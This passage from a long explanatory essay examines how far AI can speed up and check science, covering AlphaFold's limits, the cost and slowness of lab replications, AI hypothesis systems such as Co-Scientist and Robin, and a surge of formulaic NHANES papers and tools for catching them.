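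A mutation that changes one residue can disable a protein, but it barely changes the set of related proteins that AlphaFold relies on, so the predicted shape and its confidence scores may stay almost the same. A doctor can't conclude from an unchanged prediction that a patient's mutation is harmless.

Many proteins also switch between several shapes, but each database entry shows only one. In 2024, CASP's competitors generally predicted alternative shapes poorly unless a similar structure was available, although there were few targets. Some regions of proteins have no fixed shape. In human proteins, 42% of residues have confidence scores below 70, and many of these are probably in such regions, where an experiment often wouldn't find one fixed structure either.

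Predictions of complexes, in which several proteins bind to each other, have improved greatly but have not reached experimental accuracy. Antibodies are especially hard because they don't share an evolutionary history with the molecules they bind, so AlphaFold lacks one of its main clues. In 2024, results were poor for three of the eight antibody targets. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on complexes, but the difference disappeared when researchers had AlphaFold 2 generate very large numbers of candidates. CASP's official ranking put AlphaFold 3 ahead on easier targets but not on harder ones.

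The AlphaFold database now also includes complexes. Han, Tsenkov and colleagues, in *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, predicted 23 million pairs made of two copies of the same protein and released 1.75 million of them as high-confidence. They tested their main cutoff on 1,968 proteins that form such pairs in the PDB and 2,211 that appear there as single copies. Of the proteins that passed, 86% form pairs in the PDB, but the cutoff missed about a third of the proteins that do.

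That 86% may not apply to the database. It implies that roughly 210 of the 2,211 single proteins, or nearly 10%, passed the cutoff, whereas only about 7% of the 23 million predictions were released. If most of the 23 million proteins don't form pairs, a large share of the released predictions could be false positives, although two further filters should have removed some. Han and colleagues also predicted 7.6 million pairs of different proteins, but they consider their cutoff too poorly calibrated for those and describe the 57,000 that passed as only tentatively high-confidence.

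Designed proteins have no evolutionary relatives unless the designer started from a natural protein. Designers often use AlphaFold to screen candidates, keeping those predicted to fold into the intended shape. A high score is only a proxy, because it doesn't show that cells can make the protein or that the protein will do its job. Selecting for high scores also favours designs that score well because of the network's mistakes.

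### Experiments since AlphaFold

Experimentalists are determining more structures. RCSB PDB counts 11,479 releases in 2019, the year before AlphaFold 2's success in CASP, and 17,629 in 2025. That is an increase of 54%, compared with 23% over the previous six years. Not all of the increase can be attributed to AlphaFold, because cryo-EM was improving rapidly at the same time. Cryo-EM accounted for 45.3% of new submissions in 2025, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*.

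AlphaFold makes some experiments easier. An X-ray detector records how strong the scattered waves are but not how they line up, and researchers need both to compute a map of the protein. If they have a similar structure, they can often use it to fill in the missing information. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which an AlphaFold prediction worked after every candidate from the PDB had failed. By January 2023, about 850 PDB entries came from papers that had used AlphaFold, though some of those structures would surely have appeared without it.

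A predicted protein structure can therefore make it easier to check the prediction by experiment, whereas a chemist who knows a crystal's computed energy still has to find a way to make the crystal. But a prediction could also bias the structure that researchers derive with its help. Terwilliger's maps are somewhat reassuring, because many of the predicted side chains did not match them even though AlphaFold had helped produce the maps.

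*Structure determination by cryoEM at 100 keV* presents a microscope design that could cost a tenth as much as current models.

Part of the growth in experiments may come from studying the same proteins repeatedly. Drug researchers soak crystals of one protein in hundreds of small molecules to see which ones bind and where. The drug-discovery blog Practical Fragments (2025) estimates that about a dozen X-ray facilities could produce 100,000 such structures a year if they all matched a leading British one. That is more than five times the PDB's current annual total. These experiments would show how small molecules bind, which predictions often get wrong, but they would hardly reduce the number of proteins that have only a prediction.

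### A library or a backlog

Terwilliger and colleagues suggest treating AlphaFold's predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". On this view, the 241 million structures are a library in which every entry comes with a warning that it may be wrong, and calling them a backlog is misleading. As with the predicted crystals, an unchecked entry does no harm until someone relies on it.

Users also need different levels of accuracy. Terwilliger and colleagues point out that a typical error of 1.1 Å may hardly matter to someone comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures can differ by 2 or 3 Å. The same error could mislead a chemist working out how a drug fits into a protein, and companies start drug projects from predicted structures.

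The library argument works well for a biologist who looks up one protein, reads the scores and plans an experiment, but it is less convincing when software processes predictions in bulk. *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025) reports that researchers have used the database to annotate protein functions at scale and to identify drug targets. The paper examines a bias in the predicted structures that can affect AI models that design proteins. AlphaFold 3's training data reportedly included structures predicted by AlphaFold 2.

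Software can also misread the confidence scores. AlphaFold's files store them in the column that experimental files use for the B-factor, a number that rises as an atom's position becomes less certain. A program written for experimental structures will therefore treat the most reliable parts of a prediction as the least reliable. The main crystallography packages now convert the scores, but a script written for experimental files may not.

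In October 2026, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI also began to display experimental findings next to the database's predictions. An AI model extracts these findings from papers about experimental structures and adds them as notes on individual residues. Users can see what a residue does and which experiments support that, but the notes don't confirm the residue's predicted position, which could still be several ångströms off.

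## Laboratory biology: AI-generated hypotheses at the bench

Biologists test ideas about drugs and genes on cells, tissue or live animals. AI systems now produce such ideas in hours and can interpret some of the results. But the experiments still depend on how fast cells grow, how long animals take to breed, and whether another laboratory will share its materials.

### What a replication costs

From 2013 to 2020 the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. It completed 50 of them, from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, put the final cost at about $53,000 per experiment. Since the project completed about two experiments per paper, checking a paper cost roughly $115,000, and it took almost four years on average:

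| Phase | Average length in weeks |
|---|---|
| Designing the experiments | 30 |
| Peer review of the plan | 19 |
| Preparation | 12 |
| Work at the bench | 90 |
| Analysis and writing | 24 |
| Peer review of the results | 22 |
| Total | 197 |

Most replications don't go through two rounds of peer review, but even without them the work would have taken three years.

Of the 143 experiments that the project failed to complete, 117 never started. The team dropped 83 after corresponding with the original authors, and dropped others during planning and review. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it from the paper alone. Some papers left out how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse, or which product they used to detect a protein. The original authors were extremely helpful with 26% of the experiments, but gave no help or never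 replied for 32%. The team could not get any of the original data for 68% of the experiments, so it often had to estimate results by measuring the bars in published graphs.

Materials caused further delays. For 136 experiments, the team asked the authors for cell lines, antibodies, animals or other materials that nobody sold, and the authors were willing to share them for 94. Even then the materials did not always arrive. One group agreed to send a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but more than a year later the legal agreement for the transfer was still unfinished. The team eventually remade the plasmid from scratch.

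Of the 76 experiments that started, 51 needed changes to a plan that experts had already reviewed, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. In one experiment, mice received cancer cells that were supposed to glow so that researchers could follow the disease. The mice became ill but didn't glow, so the team had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study before it could test the drug. Another experiment required at least 80% of a batch of brain cancer cells to take up a gene. The team tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions but never reached 80%, and it stopped when the costs grew too high, without having tested the original claim.

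A completed experiment may not settle the question either. Before one replication of a study on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, reviewers did not object to the use of different cell lines from the original study. When the replication found no statistically significant effect, reviewers suggested that the different cell lines were the reason. They may be right, but finding out would take another experiment. In the ratio C_eff = c / κ, the $53,000 is c, and the effective cost, C_eff, is higher.

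The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative spent far less. Its budget was 1.2 million reais, about $208,000, according to eLife's *Reproducibility*, an interview with the project's coordinators. Fifty-six laboratories produced 143 replications of 56 experiments. A committee that had not seen the results judged whether each replication had followed a sound procedure, and 97 passed. That comes to about $1,450 per replication and $2,140 per valid one. The project chose three common methods, and the budget presumably didn't cover the participating scientists' salaries. The American project paid for more elaborate experiments, and more than half of its laboratories were commercial contractors.

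The Brazilian project was inexpensive but slow. It began in early 2018, and *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* (Amaral, Neves and colleagues, 2019) projected results for 2021, but the team did not post them until April 2025. The cancer replications often produced weaker evidence than the original studies. Between 15% and 45% of the Brazilian experiments replicated, depending on the criterion.

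Journals publish extremely few replications, so nearly all biology results still await one, though nobody keeps a count. Other researchers use these results anyway. Errington and colleagues cite evidence that companies and hospitals often start clinical trials based on findings that no second laboratory has confirmed.

### What cannot be hurried

Some of these delays come from bad habits that scientists could change, such as leaving details out of papers. Others come from the organisms. Suppose a biologist needs mice with two copies of each of two mutations, and has one line of mice for each mutation. All the pups of the first cross will have one copy of each mutation. If the biologist mates these pups with each other, and the two genes are inherited independently, one in 16 of their offspring will have two copies of each mutation.

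A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, and a pup needs roughly seven more before it can breed, so the first suitable mice are born about 13 weeks after the first mating. The animal experiments in the cancer project called for 30 animals on average. Because only one pup in 16 is suitable, the biologist needs about 480 pups, or 60 litters of eight, to get 30 mice. With enough cages, all 60 litters can be born in the same week, but extra cages don't shorten the pregnancies. If the experiment concerns a disease of old age, the biologist then has to wait for the mice to grow old.

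Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, adds delays unrelated to biology. Laboratories wait for samples to arrive, for time on shared instruments, and for committees to approve work with animals or dangerous microbes. A new scientist needs years of training to work independently.

Experienced scientists also need time to learn an unfamiliar technique. The Brazilian laboratories had to register their plans in advance, but they found it hard to specify a method they had not yet used, and they often broke their own protocols. The coordinators say that if they started again, they would let each laboratory run a pilot experiment first, which would make the final results more reliable but delay them.

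Blekhman uses Amdahl's law to estimate how much AI can help. Under this engineering principle, speeding up one part of a process saves at most the share of time that part takes. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by slightly less than 5%. In the cancer project, the average replication took 197 weeks, including 54 for design, analysis and writing. If AI had eliminated those phases, the replication would still have taken 143 weeks, a saving of 27%. The real saving would have been smaller, because the team spent part of the design phase getting answers from the original authors.

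However, the law assumes that the projects stay the same. If better hypotheses raised the share of projects that succeed from one in ten to one in five, each project would take as long as before, but scientists would need half as many projects for each success. Whether AI can do this depends on how good its hypotheses are compared with the ones scientists would otherwise test.

### Google's Co-Scientist

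In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that propose biological hypotheses. Google's Co-Scientist uses several AI agents to generate, criticise and revise ideas. A tournament ranks the ideas, and scientists decide which ones to test.

Two of its three biological tests involved new experiments. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, Google's researchers asked for existing drugs that might work against the disease. For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, scientists wanted treatments that act on the chemical changes controlling how active genes are. *AI co-scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery* gives the numbers:

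| | Leukaemia | Liver fibrosis |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked proposals | 30 | 15 |
| Proposals that experts chose to test | 5 | 3 |
| Proposals that worked | 3 | 2 |
| Test material | Cancer cells | Small lab-grown pieces of human liver tissue |

The sample is tiny, with five successes out of eight. Three out of five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The experts also chose which proposals to test, so some of the credit belongs to them. Google Research describes all three tests as having experts in the loop. There was also no comparison group of drugs the same experts would have picked without the system. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, so without a comparison it is hard to know how much Co-Scientist contributed.

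The experts left the other 37 top-ranked proposals untested. A reader who commented on Blekhman's essay notes that when ideas multiply faster than experiments, the ranking increasingly determines which ideas get tested. Google had human experts rate the system's ideas for novelty and likely impact, but these ratings are only a proxy for whether the ideas are true. The commenter suggests testing two or three low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones and repeating this over many screens. If the low-ranked candidates worked just as often, the ranking would not help scientists choose what to test. These checks would use some of the scarce experiments, but scientists would learn how much to trust the ranking in the rest.

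The third test concerned how antibiotic resistance genes spread between bacterial species. Co-Scientist proposed a mechanism that a research group had already found in experiments but had not yet published. Checking the proposal took almost no extra work because the group had already done the experiments. The same approach could test many AI hypotheses with little extra work, provided the literature the system reads does not reveal the answer, but it works only for questions that someone has already answered.

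None of the proposals is close to being a new treatment. Nature Asia notes that the leukaemia drugs still need rigorous testing before and during clinical trials. The liver results have a further problem. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that existing laboratory models do not accurately reproduce how fibrosis develops in people. One of the two successful liver drugs was already approved for another illness, so doctors know something about its side effects, but that approval is not evidence that it helps patients with fibrosis.

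Repeating the five successful experiments as carefully as the cancer project did, at its average price per experiment, would cost about $265,000. Repeating tests on cells should cost less because they don't need live animals, but the follow-up experiments that would bring a drug closer to patients do.

### FutureHouse's Robin

The second system, Robin, comes from FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, and automates more of the work. According to Clinical Laboratory International, two of its agents search the literature, and a third analyses laboratory data and suggests the next experiment. People still carry out the experiments.

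Robin worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina swallows the debris that light-sensing cells shed. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make this layer swallow more of it. It suggested candidates, scientists tested them, and Robin used the results to plan further work. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, the tests confirmed an effect for KL001 and for ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for other purposes. Robin also proposed measuring which genes became more active in the treated cells. One was ABCA1, which helps cells get rid of fats and could become a drug target.

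According to the commenter on Blekhman's essay, Robin suggested using retinal cells taken directly from donors and real debris from light-sensing cells. The laboratory instead used a standard cell line and small beads because they were available and quick to use. A drug that makes the cell line take in more beads may not make a patient's retina clear more debris. FutureHouse (2025) later reported a follow-up in human retinal stem cells, which resemble the real tissue more closely.

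Ripasudil is already in clinical use, which could save some of the early safety work, but researchers would still have to show that enough of the drug reaches the back of the eye and that patients keep more of their sight. KL001 is much further from use because nobody has ever given it to a person. FutureHouse itself said the finding needed more validation before anyone could consider it a viable treatment, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*.

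Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) observes that both systems dealt largely with simple hypotheses of the form "this drug will work for that". Such hypotheses are among the cheapest in biology to test for the first time, because a laboratory can buy an existing drug, add it to cells and measure the effect within days. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well AI would do with hypotheses that take longer to test, such as a theory of why a disease takes decades to develop.

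Both papers also recommend better access to negative results. Scientists rarely publish failed experiments, so a system that learns from the literature can propose an idea that several laboratories have already tried without success. Testing it again uses up an experiment on a result those laboratories already had.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* also took a long time to publish. Google posted a first version in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper 15 months later.

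### The dispute over an enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model had played a role in a biological discovery (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A research group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

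"Discover" can refer to noticing that certain enzymes belong together, working out what they might do, or showing at the bench that they do it. Claude could have made a real contribution to one of these steps and depended on the group for the others, since "helped discover" fits almost any division of the work.

Another laboratory could confirm that the enzymes work as described by repeating the experiments, but this wouldn't settle who found what. For that, outsiders would need dated laboratory notebooks and a full record of what the scientists told Claude and when. The same is true of Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes proof.

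If an AI system reaches the same explanation as a research group without having seen the group's work, the agreement gives the explanation some independent support. The agreement adds very little if the group supplied its findings first, because the system may be rewording them.

### Automated laboratories

Both *Nature* papers call for closer links with automated laboratories, which already run some experiments in very large numbers. For *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI connected its model to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company. In cell-free protein synthesis, scientists break cells open, keep the machinery that makes proteins, and add DNA, salts, fuel and other chemicals. The mixture then produces the protein that the DNA encodes, without any living cells.

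GPT-5 designed the mixtures, the robots prepared them and measured the results, and GPT-5 used the data to design the next round. People still prepared and loaded the materials. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40% compared with the best earlier method.

The 36,000 reactions are 720 times the number of experiments the cancer project completed, but each of those experiments tested a separate claim, and many required their own cells, animals and techniques. The reactions were all meant to find a cheaper way to make one fluorescent protein. It glows when it forms correctly, so a machine could measure the yield by shining light on the plate. The best mixture may not work as well for other proteins, and most of their yields would take more effort to measure.

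The three methods in the Brazilian project show how unevenly such automation would help:

| Method | What scientists do | Suitability for robots |
|---|---|---|
| MTT assay | Add a dye that changes colour in living cells, and measure the colour | Good, once the cells have grown |
| RT-PCR | Copy and measure the RNA that a gene produces | Good, though preparing tissue samples can be harder |
| Elevated plus maze | Watch how long a rodent stays on the open arms of a raised platform, as a measure of anxiety | Poor, since people have to breed, house and handle the animals |

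The first two methods mostly involve moving small amounts of liquid, and they give a number within hours or days. Robots could probably make them more consistent as well as faster. The Brazilian coordinators found that results varied a lot between laboratories even when the scientists did not know what the original study had found, and they suspect that the technical complexity of the methods was partly responsible. A robot follows the same steps each time and records them, which would also solve the problem of details missing from papers. However, a robot will also repeat any mistake in the protocol, so a second laboratory with different equipment would still be useful.

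Some companies are trying to speed up animal work too. Blekhman describes a San Francisco startup, Capable, which announced a laboratory that can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules uses AI to design drugs. The company got most of the speed by keeping mice on site, getting protocols approved in advance, and having veterinarians on standby.

Capable's approach removes waiting between steps, which accounts for much of the delay in ordinary laboratories, but it doesn't shorten the steps that depend on the animals. A test lasting a few hours can measure how much of a drug reaches a mouse's blood but can't show whether a tumour stays small for two months. Advance approval works only for experiments similar enough to the ones the committee has already considered.

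Automation would have done little about the cancer project's largest losses, since most of the experiments the team dropped never reached the bench. Robots can't obtain transfer agreements from universities or replies from authors. But cheaper bench work would have left more money for other experiments, and the team had abandoned some viable ones to save resources for those closer to completion.

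So far, robots have mainly helped laboratories run more short experiments with liquids, which can lengthen the queue for slower experiments. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 compounds a year on cells, 2% of them seem to work, and it can follow up 20 a year in mice. It can then follow up every promising compound. If robots allow it to test 10,000 compounds a year, it will have 200 promising ones, and 180 of them will have to wait. The laboratory still benefits, because it can choose the best 20 of the 200, but how much depends on how well a strong effect in cells predicts an effect in mice, and for many diseases that prediction is poor.

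## Epidemiology: papers mined from public health surveys

Epidemiologists study how health relates to people's diets, habits and surroundings, often using data that others have collected. For the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), US health workers interview and examine about 10,000 people in each two-year round and run laboratory tests on them. Anyone can download the results for free. With ready-made software, a researcher can quickly find out whether people with low vitamin D are more likely to be depressed. Testing whether low vitamin D causes depression takes far longer, because someone has to recruit new people and follow them for years, ideally in a randomised trial. No general rule requires that test before a journal publishes the link.

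### One template, 341 papers

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched two literature databases for titles containing "NHANES", a form of "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". They kept the papers that linked a single predictor, such as a nutrient or a blood marker, to a health condition. This left 341 papers published between January 2014 and 9 October 2024:

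| Period | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | About 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, up to 9 October | 190 |

Most of these papers use the same method. The authors pick one predictor and one condition and calculate an odds ratio, which compares the odds of having the condition between people with high and low values of the predictor. They usually adjust for a few other factors, such as age, sex and smoking. To produce another paper, they only need to change the predictor or the condition. The 341 papers cover 169 predictors and 138 conditions, which could form 23,322 pairs. One research group submitted two papers on the same measure of body shape at the same time, one linking it to calcium deposits in the main artery and the other to cognitive impairment, and two journals accepted them.

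Suchak and colleagues object that conditions such as depression have many interacting causes, so a paper about one predictor can mislead readers even if its calculations are right. They do not claim that all these papers are wrong. Their search was narrow, whereas a simple PubMed search for NHANES found 4,926 papers from 2023 and 7,876 from 2024, though many may be sound.

### How many positive findings are true

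A statistical test can find a link in a sample even if none exists in the wider population. At the usual threshold of 0.05, this happens in 5% of tests of links that don't exist. A test can also miss a real link. Its power is the probability that it detects one, and researchers often aim for 0.8. How far to trust a positive finding also depends on how many of the tested links are real. For every 1,000 links tested:

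| | 1 in 10 is real | 1 in 100 is real |
|---|---|---|
| Real links | 100 | 10 |
| Real links that the tests detect | 80 | 8 |
| False positives | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of positive findings that are true | 64% | 14% |

In general, if a fraction π of the tested links is real, the share of positive findings that are true is

0.8π / (0.8π + 0.05(1 − π))

When researchers test a link because earlier experiments point to it, their results may be as good as those in the first column or better. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (Mainous, 2025) describes groups that seem to correlate a whole matrix of survey variables without any hypothesis, and their results probably resemble the second column. A reader can't use the p-value to tell the two kinds of result apart, because it measures how easily chance alone could produce a link at least as strong as the one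 observed.

Authors can also raise the number of false positives by choosing which data to analyse. Suchak and colleagues found that 10 of 14 papers about one index of inflammation used only some of the available years. Two of them linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed for 1999 to 2020. If an author tries five independent subsets and reports whichever gives a positive result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to 23%, though it rises less if the subsets overlap.

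### Twenty-eight links with depression

Depression was the most studied condition, and 28 papers each reported a statistically significant link to it. None corrected for the number of links that other groups were testing in the same data. Suchak and colleagues therefore treated the 28 results as one large study and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings that remain significant.

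The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. It multiplies each by the number of tests and by a factor that allows for related tests (about 3.93 for 28 tests), then divides by the rank. The 15th-smallest p-value was 0.008, from a paper on muscle mass. Its corrected value is 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15, or 0.059, which is just above the threshold of 0.05, so the finding is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 findings survived the correction. Two papers had linked depression to physical activity, and only one of those findings survived.

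The 15 other links could still be real, but the evidence for them is weak. But there were probably more than 28 tests, because researchers may have tried many other predictors without publishing the results. Suppose they tried all 169 predictors, and every unpublished result was weaker than the published ones. A link between depression and inflammatory bowel disease, which passed the correction with an original p-value of 0.002, would then have a corrected p-value of about 0.15 and fail.

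Such corrections don't address confounding, in which a third factor produces a link between two others. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, give vitamin D as an example. Three NHANES papers reported that people with low vitamin D were more likely to be depressed. Diaz-Amaya and colleagues found that this link disappeared once they adjusted for diet quality and food security. People who struggle to afford good food may be short of vitamin D and also depressed for other reasons. A larger survey would only make the misleading link more statistically significant. The three simpler papers have 30 citations, and the more careful one has 2.

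### The same result six times

Maupin and colleagues also searched for NHANES papers that tested the same predictor against the same condition, with at most small differences in the years or ages covered. They found 411 such papers from January 2021 to July 2025. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers in their search only doubled. Within one year, six papers linked chronic kidney disease to the oxidative balance score, which combines aspects of diet and lifestyle.

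A replication needs new data, but six papers that draw on the same survey rounds analyse many of the same people. If chance produced a link in that sample, it will probably show up in all six, and a reader could mistake their agreement for one discovery and five replications.

The growth extends well beyond NHANES. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) used publication counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast how many papers would use each of 36 health and biomedical datasets. In 2025, the paper counts for nine datasets exceeded the forecast range, and the papers' titles had also become increasingly similar. These nine datasets appeared in 23,005 papers that year, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast. The number of genomics papers, the comparison group, grew by a factor of only 1.4.

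Those 11,577 papers are not necessarily false or worthless. UK Biobank, one of the nine datasets, had released new data, which would attract more research anyway. But some of the growth is in areas where errors could do harm. Papers using the US regulator's database of suspected drug side effects increased 5.6 times. Reporting to that database is voluntary, so researchers cannot use it to tell how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. Misleading papers could scare patients away from a useful drug or reassure them about a dangerous one.

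### The evidence for AI's part

Suchak and colleagues counted 33 papers in 2022, already eight times the earlier average. ChatGPT came out in late November of that year, so it can't explain most of them. Free software packages for extracting NHANES data also existed before ChatGPT. The much larger increases in 2023 and 2024 fit the spread of AI better, but other causes could have grown at the same time. Authors in China wrote 292 of the 316 papers published from 2021 on, compared with 2 of the 25 published before. Suchak and colleagues suggest that career incentives there may have contributed, or that a few small groups produced many papers.

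Maupin and colleagues showed that AI could speed up this kind of work. They had chatbots paraphrase three published papers and changed the numbers to fit different survey years. Each rewrite took about two hours, plus about two more to correct mistakes. A leading plagiarism detector found no single source that matched more than 5% of any text, so none would have raised the usual warning. They tested only one detector and don't claim that the papers would have got past a careful editor.

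AI has certainly helped to write many medical papers. *9 из 10 научных биомедицинских статей к концу 2025 года написаны с* (2026) reports an estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed traces of AI writing or editing by the end of 2025. Researchers derived it from the frequency of 379 words that became more common after ChatGPT's release. The estimate includes papers in which AI only polished the English, and readers can't tell from it who chose the hypothesis or ran the analysis. In samples of equal length, the traces were about twice as common in discussion sections as in descriptions of methods.

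Peter Degen, Andrea Riebler and Leonhard Held looked for the source of a similar surge in papers using the Global Burden of Disease, a database of health estimates for 204 countries. Riebler had noticed that yearly citations of a forecasting method she and Held published in 2017 had jumped from 70 to more than 250. According to Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Wzrost cytowań zaniepokoił uczoną. Prace naukowe z chińskich „fabryk”?*, the team examined 713 papers to see whether they came from a paper mill, a business that sells finished manuscripts. The analyses used many software versions, and the graphs differed in detail, which suggests that the papers came from many separate authors. Some of them probably used commercial software made for this database. One Chinese company sells such software alongside AI writing tools and advertises a publishable paper in under two hours.

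Spick and colleagues concede that they can't tell paper mills from individuals working separately with AI. The publisher Frontiers, in *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025), cautions against blaming AI itself. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that AI has made an existing template quicker to use. Nobody has measured how many of the extra papers would have appeared without AI.

### What journals now ask for

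Since May 2025, Frontiers has required simple NHANES studies to include a new experiment or data from the authors' own institution. A similar rule from July 2024 covered Mendelian randomisation studies, which use genetic variants to estimate whether a trait causes a disease. Submissions of these studies fell by more than 70%. 康's *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (2026) reports that Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 simple papers based on public data in a year, including over 3,000 that used NHANES.

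Frontiers now in effect requires researchers to check their findings against data from a second group of patients. This check is much weaker than following people for years, but it can expose a chance finding. The rule could keep out useful work, such as Diaz-Amaya's reanalysis of vitamin D, which seems to have used only NHANES data. Authors can also send a rejected paper elsewhere, and Maupin and colleagues suspect that restrictions at some publishers have diverted weak papers rather than reduced their number.

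Other journals have chosen milder rules. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, write that both Frontiers and PLOS stopped considering studies based solely on NHANES. In its own, less strict announcement, PLOS asks editors to apply common standards for the research question and the age of the data. The *Journal of Global Health* requires five declarations, which Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025) set out in *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*. Authors must list their recent papers of the same kind, explain what is original, cite similar studies of the same data, describe how they handled multiple testing, and disclose their use of AI. Rudan and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on honest answers. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* (2026)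 adds that AI can write the explanations too.

Spick and colleagues would rather control access to the data and make researchers register their analyses in advance. Registration would help with multiple testing by showing how many links researchers had planned to test. Access controls alone may not achieve much. Two of the nine fast-growing datasets, a survey of older people in China and a collection of intensive-care records, already required an application or credentials, and papers using them still more than doubled. Spick and colleagues also suggest treating any simple link in a public dataset as effectively already available online, so that journals would have no reason to publish it.

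Publication matters because people act on papers. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers from a suspected paper mill and reports that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited them. These are not the NHANES papers, and nobody seems to have traced how often guidelines cite the NHANES papers.

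### Agents that rerun analyses

AI can also make some checks easier. K-Dense's *Reproduction, Not Generation, Is AI's Killer App for Science*, a blog post by a company that sells AI tools for research, argues that AI is more useful for checking old claims than for making new ones. It cites a 2026 study by Alizadeh and colleagues, who gave AI agents the data and code from 54 social science papers. Claude Code reproduced 93% of the 221 results and 78% of the papers. The figure for papers may be lower because a paper counts only when all its results match, and papers had about four results on average. Earlier agents had rarely scored above 35% to 40% on comparable work.

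Alizadeh and colleagues included only papers whose code they already knew would run. Most authors don't provide code that runs. Degen and colleagues found shared code for only one of the 713 Global Burden of Disease papers they examined, and they want journals to require code at submission. When the data are public, an agent could try to rebuild the analysis from the written description, but if its numbers differed from the published ones, nobody would know whether the paper was wrong or had left out a step.

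Agents are much worse at judging papers than at rerunning their analyses. K-Dense reports that the best off-the-shelf agent scored 21.4% on REPRO-Bench, which tests how well agents assess whether a social science paper is reproducible and sound.

### Automatic error detection

Computers can search for some faults without rerunning anything. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University automatically checked 97.1 million references in medical papers and classified 4,046 as fabricated, according to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026). About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 by early 2026. This check works well because a database can show whether a cited paper exists, though not whether the paper supports the claim.

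Errors of reasoning or analysis are harder to find. *The Verification Bottleneck* puts the recall of current AI at 21%, so it finds about one in five of the errors in a set of manuscripts. Suppose 30 of 100 papers contain a serious error and the AI flags about 6 of them, with no false alarms. About 24 of the 94 papers it passes are still wrong, so a clean result lowers the chance of an error only from 30% to about 25%. False alarms would add to the editors' work, and Ma notes that precision, the share of flagged errors that are real, is also low in such tests. Newer models may do better.

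Screening for suspicious wording is easier but proves less. *AI analysis shows fake studies may be flooding cancer research worldwide* (Mathur, 2026) describes a model that flagged 261,245 of 2.6 million cancer papers because their titles and abstracts resembled those of known paper-mill products. Such a model can flag honest authors who write formulaic abstracts and miss dishonest ones who use a chatbot to make theirs more original.

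### Chance, confounding and cause

If an agent reruns one of the vitamin D papers and gets the same odds ratio, it has confirmed the arithmetic. The result could still be a product of chance, because the agent used the same people. Diet could still explain it. Depression could also come first, since depressed people may spend less time outdoors and so make less vitamin D. Each of these possibilities calls for a different check:

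| Possible problem | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| A mistake in the calculation | Rerunning the code |
| A convenient choice of years or age groups | Repeating the analysis with all the data |
| Chance | Testing the link in new people |
| A confounder that the survey measured | Adding it to the analysis |
| Depression causing low vitamin D | Following people who are not depressed at the start |
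| A confounder that nobody measured | A randomised trial |

AI agents could carry out the first, second and fourth checks in bulk, though someone who knows the subject would have to decide which confounders matter. Agents could also often test whether a link arose by chance, because NHANES recruits new people for every round. The data for 2021 to 2023 came out in September 2024, too late for nearly all of the 341 papers to use, so an agent could test many of their links on people who weren't in the original data. Many papers combine several rounds, and a single round has fewer people, so this test would miss some weak but real links.

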